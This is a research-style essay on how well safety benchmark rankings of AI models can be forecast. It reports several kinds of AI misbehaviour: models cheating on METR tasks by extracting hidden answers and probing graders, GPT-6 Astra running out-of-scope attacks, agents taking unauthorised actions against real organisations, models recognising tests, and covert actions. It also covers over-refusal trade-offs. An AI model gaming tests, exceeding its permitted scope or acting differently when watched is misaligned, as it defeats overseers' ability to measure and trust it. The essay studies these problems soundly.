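On R-Judge, the proportion of unsafe records, π, is 0.527, so a model that labelled every record unsafe would have an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. o3-mini recognised 97 per cent of the safe records, the best result among the 21 models, but its F1 was only 0.70. A publisher that switched from F1 to balanced accuracy could change the ranking without collecting any new replies.

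On AgentHarm, weak capability can improve the score. Wang and colleagues defined safety on this test as one minus the share of each harmful task that the agent completed, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails scores the same as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, had the best AgentHarm score at 0.89, but scored only 0.32 on InjecAgent for resistance to attacks. Weak capability can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Nemo scored lower than Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA and got only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

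More knowledgeable models also tended to do worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour. Depending on the test, then, safety scores may rise with capability, as Ren and colleagues warned, fall with it or do neither. A forecaster needs to check the direction on past results before using capability as a predictor.

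### Why the trade-off disappeared

An early result from the same audit suggested that models that refused harmful tasks were also too suspicious of harmless behaviour. Across seven models, the correlation (rho) between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity was −0.64. When Wang and colleagues expanded the comparison to 18 models, it was 0.02.

Seven models are too few to establish such a pattern. Random rankings of seven models give a rho at least that far from zero about one time in seven. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a rho of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. Even the result for all 18 models is imprecise, ranging from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out.

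This doesn't contradict the negative correlation between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard across 134 models. OR-Bench-Hard measures whether a model answers harmless requests, whereas R-Judge measures whether it recognises harmless actions in a record. A model could do one well and the other badly.

Wang and colleagues decline to infer a general safety factor from only 18 models and five variables, and no factor stood out when they compared the patterns in the scores with those in random data. The rankings also show little sign of one. Calculated from the published scores, rho is 0.38 between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, and −0.24 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The average is about 0.05, close to no relationship, as in the study by Li and colleagues.

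Tests of similar behaviour agreed much more closely. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm safety had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. With only 19 models, the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so the result supports a positive relationship but leaves its strength very uncertain.

Small groups can make rankings look too consistent as well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results from a company that tests AI models, showed scores for three new models on the same three tests in December 2026:

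| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The two misuse tests measure how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, and the reward-hacking test measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The three models rank in the same order on all three tests. The two misuse tests would be expected to agree because they test the same kind of safeguard. Their agreement with the reward-hacking test is more interesting, but a random ordering of three models would match one time in six.

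Comparing developers instead of individual models can also make rankings appear to reverse between tests when no model's ranking has. iAfrica's summary of the tracker, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, put Google models first for resistance to prompt injection and gave another Google model a reward-hacking rate of 62.8 per cent. The first result was for Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and the second was for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the results are for different models, they can't show whether models that resist injection are more prone to reward hacking.

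### Predicting the Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index is a useful case because a forecaster had earlier results on several of its components but no earlier round of the index itself. It combines five tests. Four of them, FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA, are based on public evaluations. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the publisher's own and checks whether models still refuse when common attack techniques are used.

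The first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including child abuse, self-harm, offensive hacking, and chemical and biological weapons. It deliberately leaves out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation. The best predictors should therefore be earlier results on refusing dangerous requests, especially from tests that include jailbreaks. Forecasters who use HarmBench should leave out the copyright requests that caused most of the disagreement in Zhang's study.

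The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests. This complicates the forecast because models that answer more of them also tend to refuse fewer harmful requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page has one set of prompts that models should refuse and another that they should answer. FORTRESS pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless version, and Scale Labs ranks models on both.

Four models from *FORTRESS* (2025) show how the ranking can depend on the weights given to risk and over-refusal. Both scores are out of 100, and lower is better. The last two columns give the average after subtracting each score from 100, first with equal weights and then with three times as much weight on risk. These weights are examples, not the ones in the index.

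| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | Equal weights | Risk weighted 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.1 | 60.9 | 41.4 |

The two original rankings are exact opposites, although *FORTRESS* probably singled out these four models because they illustrate the trade-off clearly. In the combined score, only the order of the top two models depends on which of these weights is used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads o1 if risk gets more than about 69 per cent of the weight. The other models keep their order because their risk scores are so much higher that small differences in over-refusal hardly matter.

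Earlier refusal rankings are more useful because the index gives refusals more weight. Suppose that scores for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones correlate at −0.7, close to the figures from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, and that both scores vary equally between models. With equal weights, the refusal ranking would put only about 63 per cent of pairs of models in the same order as the combined score. That rises to 84 per cent if refusals are weighted two to one, and 90 per cent at three to one.

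An over-refusal ranking used alone would predict the index poorly, and under the two heavier weightings it would put more than half the pairs of models in the wrong order. It is still useful for separating models with similar refusal rates. TruthfulQA should be of almost no use for predicting the index, because truthfulness was nearly unrelated to refusal strictness. There is also little reason to expect the agent tests of prompt injection to help, since the first version of the index does not cover them.

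The Cyber Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September measures how well agents find and fix security flaws, not whether they refuse to help attackers. A model could lead that ranking whether it refused all requests for help with an attack or none of them.

Open-weight models, such as Mistral's, create another difficulty. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without separate safety classifiers. This reflects what a determined user could do by running the model on their own computer. But an earlier score from a hosted service may include the effect of the host's filtering, which is absent from the local test.

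Any such loss of protection lowers the scores of open-weight models but not those of proprietary ones, so it can reverse the order of a pair that includes one of each. Forecasters therefore have reason to be more confident in the order within each group than in the order between groups. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, collected all their replies through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosted models. Their results should predict the order among open-weight models better than the order of those models relative to proprietary ones.

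The next edition's ranking may be harder to predict than this edition's results suggest. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks and harms that require more judgement, and it lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and malicious use of tools as future topics. More sophisticated attacks would still test refusals, so much of the current order might survive. Tests of deception or sycophancy could produce a quite different ranking of the same models, and the more weight those tests get in the index, the less useful it would be to forecast that the current order will persist.

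## New releases and whether a developer keeps its place

Most new rounds include models that did not exist during the previous one. Predicting that each new model will take the rank of its developer's previous model works only if a model's safety depends more on its developer than on the particular release.

### Developer, capability and release

A simple formula splits a model's score into parts:

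score = average + developer part + slope × capability + release part

The developer part is what a company's models have in common, perhaps because the company reuses its safety training and refusal rules. The slope is how much scores rise or fall with general capability. The release part is whatever remains, such as the effect of a training change that happened to weaken refusals.

An earlier round with several models from each developer is enough to estimate the developer parts and the slope. The estimate of the new model's capability has to come from other tests. An earlier round can show how large release parts tend to be, but not the size of the new model's own release part.

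The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' capabilities on cybersecurity tasks, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives four models' pass rates on the expert-level tasks.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 71.4% | GPT-5.4: 52.4% | 19.0 points |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview: 68.6% | Opus 4.7: 48.6% | 20.0 points |
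| OpenAI's lead | 2.8 points | 3.8 points | |

The choice of model made about six times as much difference as the choice of developer. If only one of the two developers had released its stronger model in time for a round, that developer would have led easily.

A model's developer seems to matter more on safety tests. Wang and colleagues compared 41 models from 12 developers and adjusted each model's safety rank for its capability. After this adjustment, differences between developers accounted for 34% of the variation in misalignment (harmful behaviour that no user asked for) and 57% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

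If developers account for a share ρ of the variance, the expected correlation between two models from the same developer is also ρ. If each developer then replaces its model with an equally capable one, the arcsine formula used earlier for reliability gives the share of developer pairs that keep their order.

The usual formula for the developer share in ranked data does not correct for chance. With 12 developers and about 40 models, the share would average 0.28 even if developers made no difference. The table therefore also shows the share after a standard correction, which applies if Wang and colleagues used the uncorrected formula.

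| Safety measure | Developer share | Pairs in the same order | Share after correction | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.34 | 61% | 0.08 | 53% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 0.57 | 69% | 0.41 | 63% |

Knowing the developer therefore helps modestly in predicting jailbreak results and possibly hardly at all in predicting misalignment. Even these figures may be too high for successive releases, because Wang and colleagues studied models at a single point in time. Some models from the same developer may be larger and smaller versions of one generation, which probably resemble each other more than models released a year apart.

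Wide gaps help, but less than when the same models return. For two developers whose previous models differed by a known gap,

P(same order) = Φ(ρ × gap / (√2 × SD × √(1 − ρ²)))

where SD is the standard deviation of scores across models. With a gap of two standard deviations, the probability is 0.84 if ρ is 0.57 and 0.70 if ρ is 0.34.

Knowing that a developer's new model is more capable may not help forecast how safe it will be. Wang and colleagues found that among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, averaging −0.14 for misalignment and 0.26 for jailbreaks.

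### How BenchPress predicts capability scores

Capability scores are much easier to predict. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible model-benchmark pairs, or 23.3 per cent, had a score. Most scores came from AI companies' release materials, so the test conditions varied.

They found that the matrix is close to rank 2, so two underlying factors can reproduce most of the differences between models. One factor tracks general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The other separates coding and long-document work from competition mathematics and web research.

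The best evidence for two factors is that when Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and tried to recover them, the errors were smallest with two. They also found that two factors explained over 90 per cent of the variance in parts of the matrix with no missing scores, but this is weaker evidence because those parts were small. The part with the most benchmarks had 13 benchmarks but only six models, and two factors can explain a lot of the variation among six models whatever the data.

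Their method, BenchPress, fills in the missing scores in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100.
2. It puts all the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. It fits the formula below to the known scores and uses it to predict the missing ones.
4. It converts the predictions back to the original scale.

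predicted score = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

The two u values describe the model and the two v values describe the benchmark. BenchPress finds them by holding the v values fixed while it solves for the u values, then the reverse, and repeating both steps. A penalty on large values helps keep it from fitting a few scores too closely.

The model offset alone would rank the models in the same order on every benchmark. Only the last term lets one model lead on coding and another on mathematics.

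In tests on hidden scores, the median error was 4.6 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos then tried a harder task, closer to real forecasting. For each of 27 models, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores, and predicted the rest. The typical error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

These figures overstate how useful the extra scores are, because each revealed score counts as a prediction with no error. For a model with 25 published scores, revealing ten automatically sets 40 per cent of the errors to zero.

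### Which orders BenchPress preserves

BenchPress correctly ordered 83.8 per cent of pairs of models on the same benchmark. This rose to 88.0 per cent for pairs at least two points apart and 92.1 per cent for pairs at least five points apart. These figures imply an accuracy of only about 56 per cent for pairs less than five points apart, little better than chance, though this estimate is approximate because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks. Accuracy was also lower at the top of the ranking, where BenchPress correctly identified 72.4 per cent of the models in the top tenth.

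These ordering tests used models that already had other scores in the matrix, alongside models released at about the same time. New releases would probably be harder to order.

BenchPress works poorly for a model when no other model has a similar pattern of scores. Its errors grew when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every model whose scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of the model they were predicting. Its errors on the newest third of models were also larger when they fitted it to the oldest third instead of the middle third. A release that differs sharply from its predecessors is therefore hard to predict, and it may also be the one that changes the ranking most.

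Removing all the other models from the same developer made less difference. The p-values were 0.011 and 0.094 on two measures of error, both above the study's threshold of 0.01. The first is too close to the threshold to conclude that the developer doesn't matter, but a similar model from another developer seems nearly as useful as one from the same developer.

Another experiment suggests that names do carry some information. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of similar models and asked it to predict the missing ones. Its median error was 3.5 points when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it wasn't. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had learned how each developer's models tend to score, or simply because it had memorized some published scores.

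Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds a small developer effect in capability scores. The largest pattern after general capability was strength on agentic tasks combined with weakness on vision and some mathematics. The five models that fitted it best were all Claude models, from two versions of Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4, and the five that fitted it least were all from OpenAI. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it suggests that a developer's strengths and weaknesses can last through several releases.

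None of this shows that safety scores are equally predictable. Only one of the 133 benchmarks in the BenchPress matrix, the safety part of a collection called OLMES, has safety in its name, though a few others measure truthfulness. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the other benchmark that best predicted it. The median of these best correlations was 0.97, but the safety benchmark's was 0.62, the lowest of all. By the arcsine formula, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.97 would put 92 per cent of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 71 per cent for a correlation of 0.62.

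HumanEval, a coding test, was the best predictor of results on the safety benchmark. The highest of many correlations tends to be an overestimate, so the true relationship is probably even weaker than measured.

### A steady index with a changing leader

The leading model may be unpredictable even when capability scores are predictable. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

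OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By mid-2026 the lead had changed hands another 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest stay after GPT-4's was just over three months, by OpenAI's o1, so any prediction during this period that the current leader would still be ahead six months later would have been wrong.

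The steady rise helps explain the rapid turnover. At 14 points a year, the top score rises by about 1.9 points in seven weeks, so a typical new leader needs only a small improvement. An improvement of that size is less than the uncertainty in the scores. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead in March 2025 with 144.6 points, its 90 per cent interval ran from 142.6 to 147.3. The interval overlapped with those of o1, which it replaced, and o3, which replaced it about two weeks later. Some of the changes in leader may therefore be due to measurement error.

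Broader questions can be much easier to predict. Every leader since 2023 has come from the United States, so a forecaster could have correctly predicted the next leader's country every time without knowing which model it would be. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models at seven months. At the recent rate of progress, that is about 8 points, more than four times the rise during a typical leader's stay.

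### Successive models under one safety test

To find out whether developers keep their places on safety, researchers need to give the same test to successive models from several companies. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) did this with four developers. They tested models that accept both text and images on 726 harmful prompts written by 26 professional red teamers (people who try to provoke unsafe behaviour). Human raters then made 82,256 judgements of the replies.

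| Model family | Earlier model | Later model | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rose |
| GPT | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Rose |
| Qwen | Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | Fell modestly |
| Pixtral (Mistral) | Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | Fell modestly |

Claude models appeared safest, and Pixtral models were consistently the most vulnerable. If Claude was safest in both rounds, at most one of the six pairs of developers changed order, and tau was at least 0.67. This is encouraging for the rule of giving a new model its predecessor's rank, but with only four developers, random rankings would put the same developer first and the same one last in both rounds one time in twelve.

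The gap between Claude, the safer family, and Pixtral, the more vulnerable one, narrowed because Claude got worse and Pixtral improved. Regression to the mean would have this effect, because the part of a model's score that is due to its developer carries over to the next model, but the part specific to that release does not.

The comparison also has two weaknesses as a test of persistence. Pixtral Large is a much bigger model than Pixtral 12B, so its improvement may be due more to size than to any change in Mistral's methods. Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's apparent safety to its high refusal rate, so Claude might not have kept first place on a test that also penalised over-refusal.

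Models that a developer offers at the same time can differ widely on safety evaluations. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that the two companies tested each other's models in August 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Claude models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with serious misuse. A single rank for OpenAI would have been wrong for at least some of these models. Anthropic acknowledged that its test set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, particularly on tasks with external tools.

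A newer model can also do much worse than its predecessor. In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of three OpenAI models in simulated security tests. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

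Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Astra and Sol. The percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks, each in 48 runs. With those counts, the gap would be about three standard errors, and a repeat would give the same order about 98 per cent of the time.

Capability may explain part of it, because a model must be both willing and able to complete an attack. In December, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed and GPT-5.6 Sol in none (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). In the September test, Sol might therefore have started some attacks that it lacked the skill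 to finish. Counting attempted attacks as well as completed ones would help separate willingness from skill.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, so its figures don't show how often the public version would behave this way. It also warned that signs of a simulation might have changed how the models acted.

OpenAI reported the opposite order from its own tests, with Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The company also called Astra substantially more resistant to jailbreaks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Both results could be right, since a model might follow most restrictions more reliably and still go further when given a hacking task. A forecaster who expects each release to improve on the last therefore needs to check whether that holds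 for the behaviour being tested.

In another evaluation, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are not failure rates, since one run could include several actions. They are still a reason not to assume that Anthropic's models will behave best as agents just because the company leads the AI Safety Index or because Claude models refused the most prompts in the study by Ford and colleagues.

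## Gaming, selective reporting and models that recognise tests

Developers know that others will rank their models, and they can sometimes raise a model's score without making it safer. Like changes to the test, such gaming reverses the order of two models only if the lower-scoring model's extra gain is larger than the original gap between their scores.

Suppose model A is actually three points better than model B, but B's developer gains five points by exploiting a loophole. If the loophole stays open, B leads in both rounds, and a forecast that the order will persist is correct even though the ranking is wrong. If the publisher closes the loophole after the first round, the order reverses without any change in either model. The total amount of gaming therefore matters less to a forecaster than whether it is uneven across models and whether it will continue.

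### Reporting the best of several versions

A developer can inflate its score without changing the test or the model by testing several versions and publishing only the highest score. Even if all the versions are equally good, measurement error makes their scores vary around the true level, and one scores highest by chance. If the errors are normally distributed, the amount by which the highest score is expected to exceed the true level depends only on the number of versions and the standard error of each score.

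| Versions tested | Expected excess in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 |

The excess disappears when someone retests the published version, because the new error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

The same thing happens with failure rates. If ten versions of a model each have a true failure rate of 5 per cent, and each is tested on its own 200 prompts, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 2.8 per cent. An outside laboratory that tests the version with the lowest rate on 200 new prompts should expect 5 per cent.

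In practice the versions differ in quality as well as luck, so some of the winner's lead is real. The part that vanishes on a retest is

expected drop = excess in standard units × SD of measured scores × (1 − reliability)

If real differences and measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 14.1. The best of ten versions then scores about 22 points above the average version in the first round and about 11 points above it in the next.

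### Private testing at Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues looked for this practice on Arena, using data on two million votes. They found that developers could test unreleased models under anonymous labels and keep the scores private. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 such models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

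The team measured the benefit by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

Arena, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies differed only by ordinary statistical noise. The published margins of error support this, since they imply that two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about 27 per cent of the time. But a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the better score, so the finding and the objection are compatible.

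The size of the benefit is harder to settle. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. These can't both come from the same spread of scores, since the first implies a standard deviation of 65 points and the second implies 27. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the versions were equally good, that implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible for 3,000 votes.

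An 11-point boost is small compared with the range of scores on the whole leaderboard but large compared with the gaps near the top. In the November 2026 table, only 6 points separated fourth place from eighth. The boost fades as new votes come in. If the 3,000 original votes still count, 3,000 new votes would roughly halve it to 5.5 points, and 27,000 would reduce it to about 1.

Training on Arena's data could have a more lasting effect. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2 per cent of the data and OpenAI's 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7 per cent. When they trained a model on different mixtures of data, raising Arena's share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

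LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the gain on it does not show what would happen with human voters. Any gain that carried over to human voters would survive new votes, because the model would have become better at giving answers that Arena's voters like. A forecaster should expect a lucky score to fall, but an advantage gained through training to last while the prompts and voters stay similar.

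Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on Arena in early April 2025, but users found it weaker than its rank suggested. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one available to the public. More votes would not have corrected this, because voters were rating a version that most people could not use.

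The fairness of access to private testing is still disputed. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

Under LMArena's (2025) policy, last updated on 8 September, developers may still test several versions, subject to the site's capacity. Arena lists a model only once it is publicly available and has at least 1,000 votes. If Arena collected votes before the model's release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to set a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time, and to publish every private score. The policy includes neither, so outsiders can't calculate how much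 a preliminary score should fall. Forecasters can still treat the preliminary mark as a reason to predict a small drop.

### Training on the test

Contamination can favour some models for years, because the test items stay in the training data. A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it abandoned the benchmark because many of the hidden tests were faulty and models had seen some of the answers.

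Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Most of the faulty problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that was not in the problem description.

These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the test. A model that solved every other problem but none of these would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score had already reached 80.9 per cent. Near that limit, a model can score higher if it has memorised the original fixes, which contain the missing details.

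GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled in its written reasoning the release in which a parameter that the problem required but did not mention had appeared. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. Memory could have contributed at most 6.2 points on these problems, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them without remembering the answer.

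OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem, varying its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem's description and solution. So all three had seen some of the test, but the audit does not show how much each gained from this or whether the ranking was wrong.

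The order depends on how unequal the exposure was. If a model has memorised a share m of the problems and can solve a share s of the rest,

score = m + (1 − m)s

A model that has memorised none of a test's answers and solves 60 per cent of the problems scores 60. A model that has memorised 15 per cent of the answers and solves 55 per cent of the remaining problems scores 62. The second model will probably lead every time the publisher reruns the same test, then fall behind when new problems replace the old ones.

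The replacement for a compromised test may also be flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, but later estimated that about 30 per cent of the test's tasks were broken.

Public safety prompts offer a similar opportunity, but a developer doesn't need leaked answers because the desired reply is usually a refusal. Training a model to refuse the published requests improves its score without making it safer, unless the refusals extend to similar requests. An evaluator can check whether they do by comparing the model's failure rates on published prompts and on new ones of the same kind and difficulty.

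### Working to the criteria of a company index

A company index that publishes its indicators and recommendations gives every company a list of changes that would raise its grade. Some of those changes reduce risk. A company might begin testing whether its models can help someone make biological weapons, and delay a release because of the results. Another company might already run such tests and start publishing the results, which informs the public without changing what the company does. A third might publish a safety framework that plays no part in its decisions.

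Graders who rely mainly on documents may reward all of these. Readers can look for evidence outside the documents, such as a delayed release, results from outside testers or a fall in incidents, but it often arrives late. When Meta's grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks rose in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, its grade for current harms fell. The new policies may have had little effect, or they may not yet have had time to work.

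Small targeted changes can shift a company's rank substantially when scores are close together. In the Winter 2025 edition, Alibaba Cloud was last of eight companies with 0.98 points. A rise of one letter grade in a single domain would have added 0.17 to its overall score and lifted it to fifth. The same rise for Google DeepMind would not have changed its rank.

Published advice is available to all companies, so it changes the ranking only when some act on it and others don't. Disclosure is the quickest change to make or undo, because companies can start or stop answering a survey between editions, whereas building a testing programme takes longer. A forecaster can check which companies have released new policies before the next edition comes out.

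### How to count cheating

A model can also game a test without help from its developer. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, rates a model by the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its submissions to reveal the tests used to mark them.

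METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Sol's result of 11.3 hours put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If METR had counted cheating as success, Sol would have been far ahead of Opus 4.6. The rule for scoring cheating could therefore decide a model's rank.

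As with unclear replies, the more often a model cheats, the more its score depends on the rule for scoring cheating. In an invented example, two models make 100 attempts each. Model A succeeds honestly 40 times and cheats 20 times, and model B succeeds honestly 45 times and never cheats.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 45% |
| Leave out | 50% | 45% |
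| Count as successes | 60% | 45% |

Leaving out cheating attempts assumes that model A would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. That is doubtful if a model cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it. In METR's evaluation, leaving them out also removed all the data for several long tasks, which made the interval so wide.

METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, which makes the 270-hour figure implausible. It also warned that instructions and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A forecaster can use the 11.3-hour figure to predict Sol's rank under METR's usual rule, but should allow for a large shift if METR rewrites its instructions.

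### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually estimate it by reading the model's written reasoning for remarks about graders or artificial scenarios. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave a rate of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. These are different models, so the figures don't measure how much the training contributed.

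A comparison of two versions of OLMo, an open model, better isolates the effect of training. Both started from the same base model and used the same training data, but the newer version had additional training. According to a summary by Bharadwaj, the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK's AISI found that the newer version more often mentioned being tested, and that such awareness made models look safer. OpenAI also found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task would be graded as it trained them to be more capable.

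Rates also differ between developers' models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60 per cent for evaluation awareness. Such differences could change a ranking, but percentages from different studies are not comparable because the tests and definitions differ.

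Written remarks are also an imperfect measure because models can recognise a test without mentioning it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledged its models might recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Written remarks also include false alarms. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, covered by The Decoder, models overestimated how often they were being tested.

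OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes the problem growing as models become more capable. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) explained that each generation of models is better at noticing inconsistent replies from tools, invented data, or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. A test that seemed realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next, so the publisher may need to change the test to keep measuring the same behaviour, even though an unchanged test would normally give the most stable ranking.

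### When awareness makes a model look safer, and when it doesn't

Recognising a test can make a model behave better. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) reports joint work with Apollo Research on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The two organisations trained o3 and the smaller o4-mini to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

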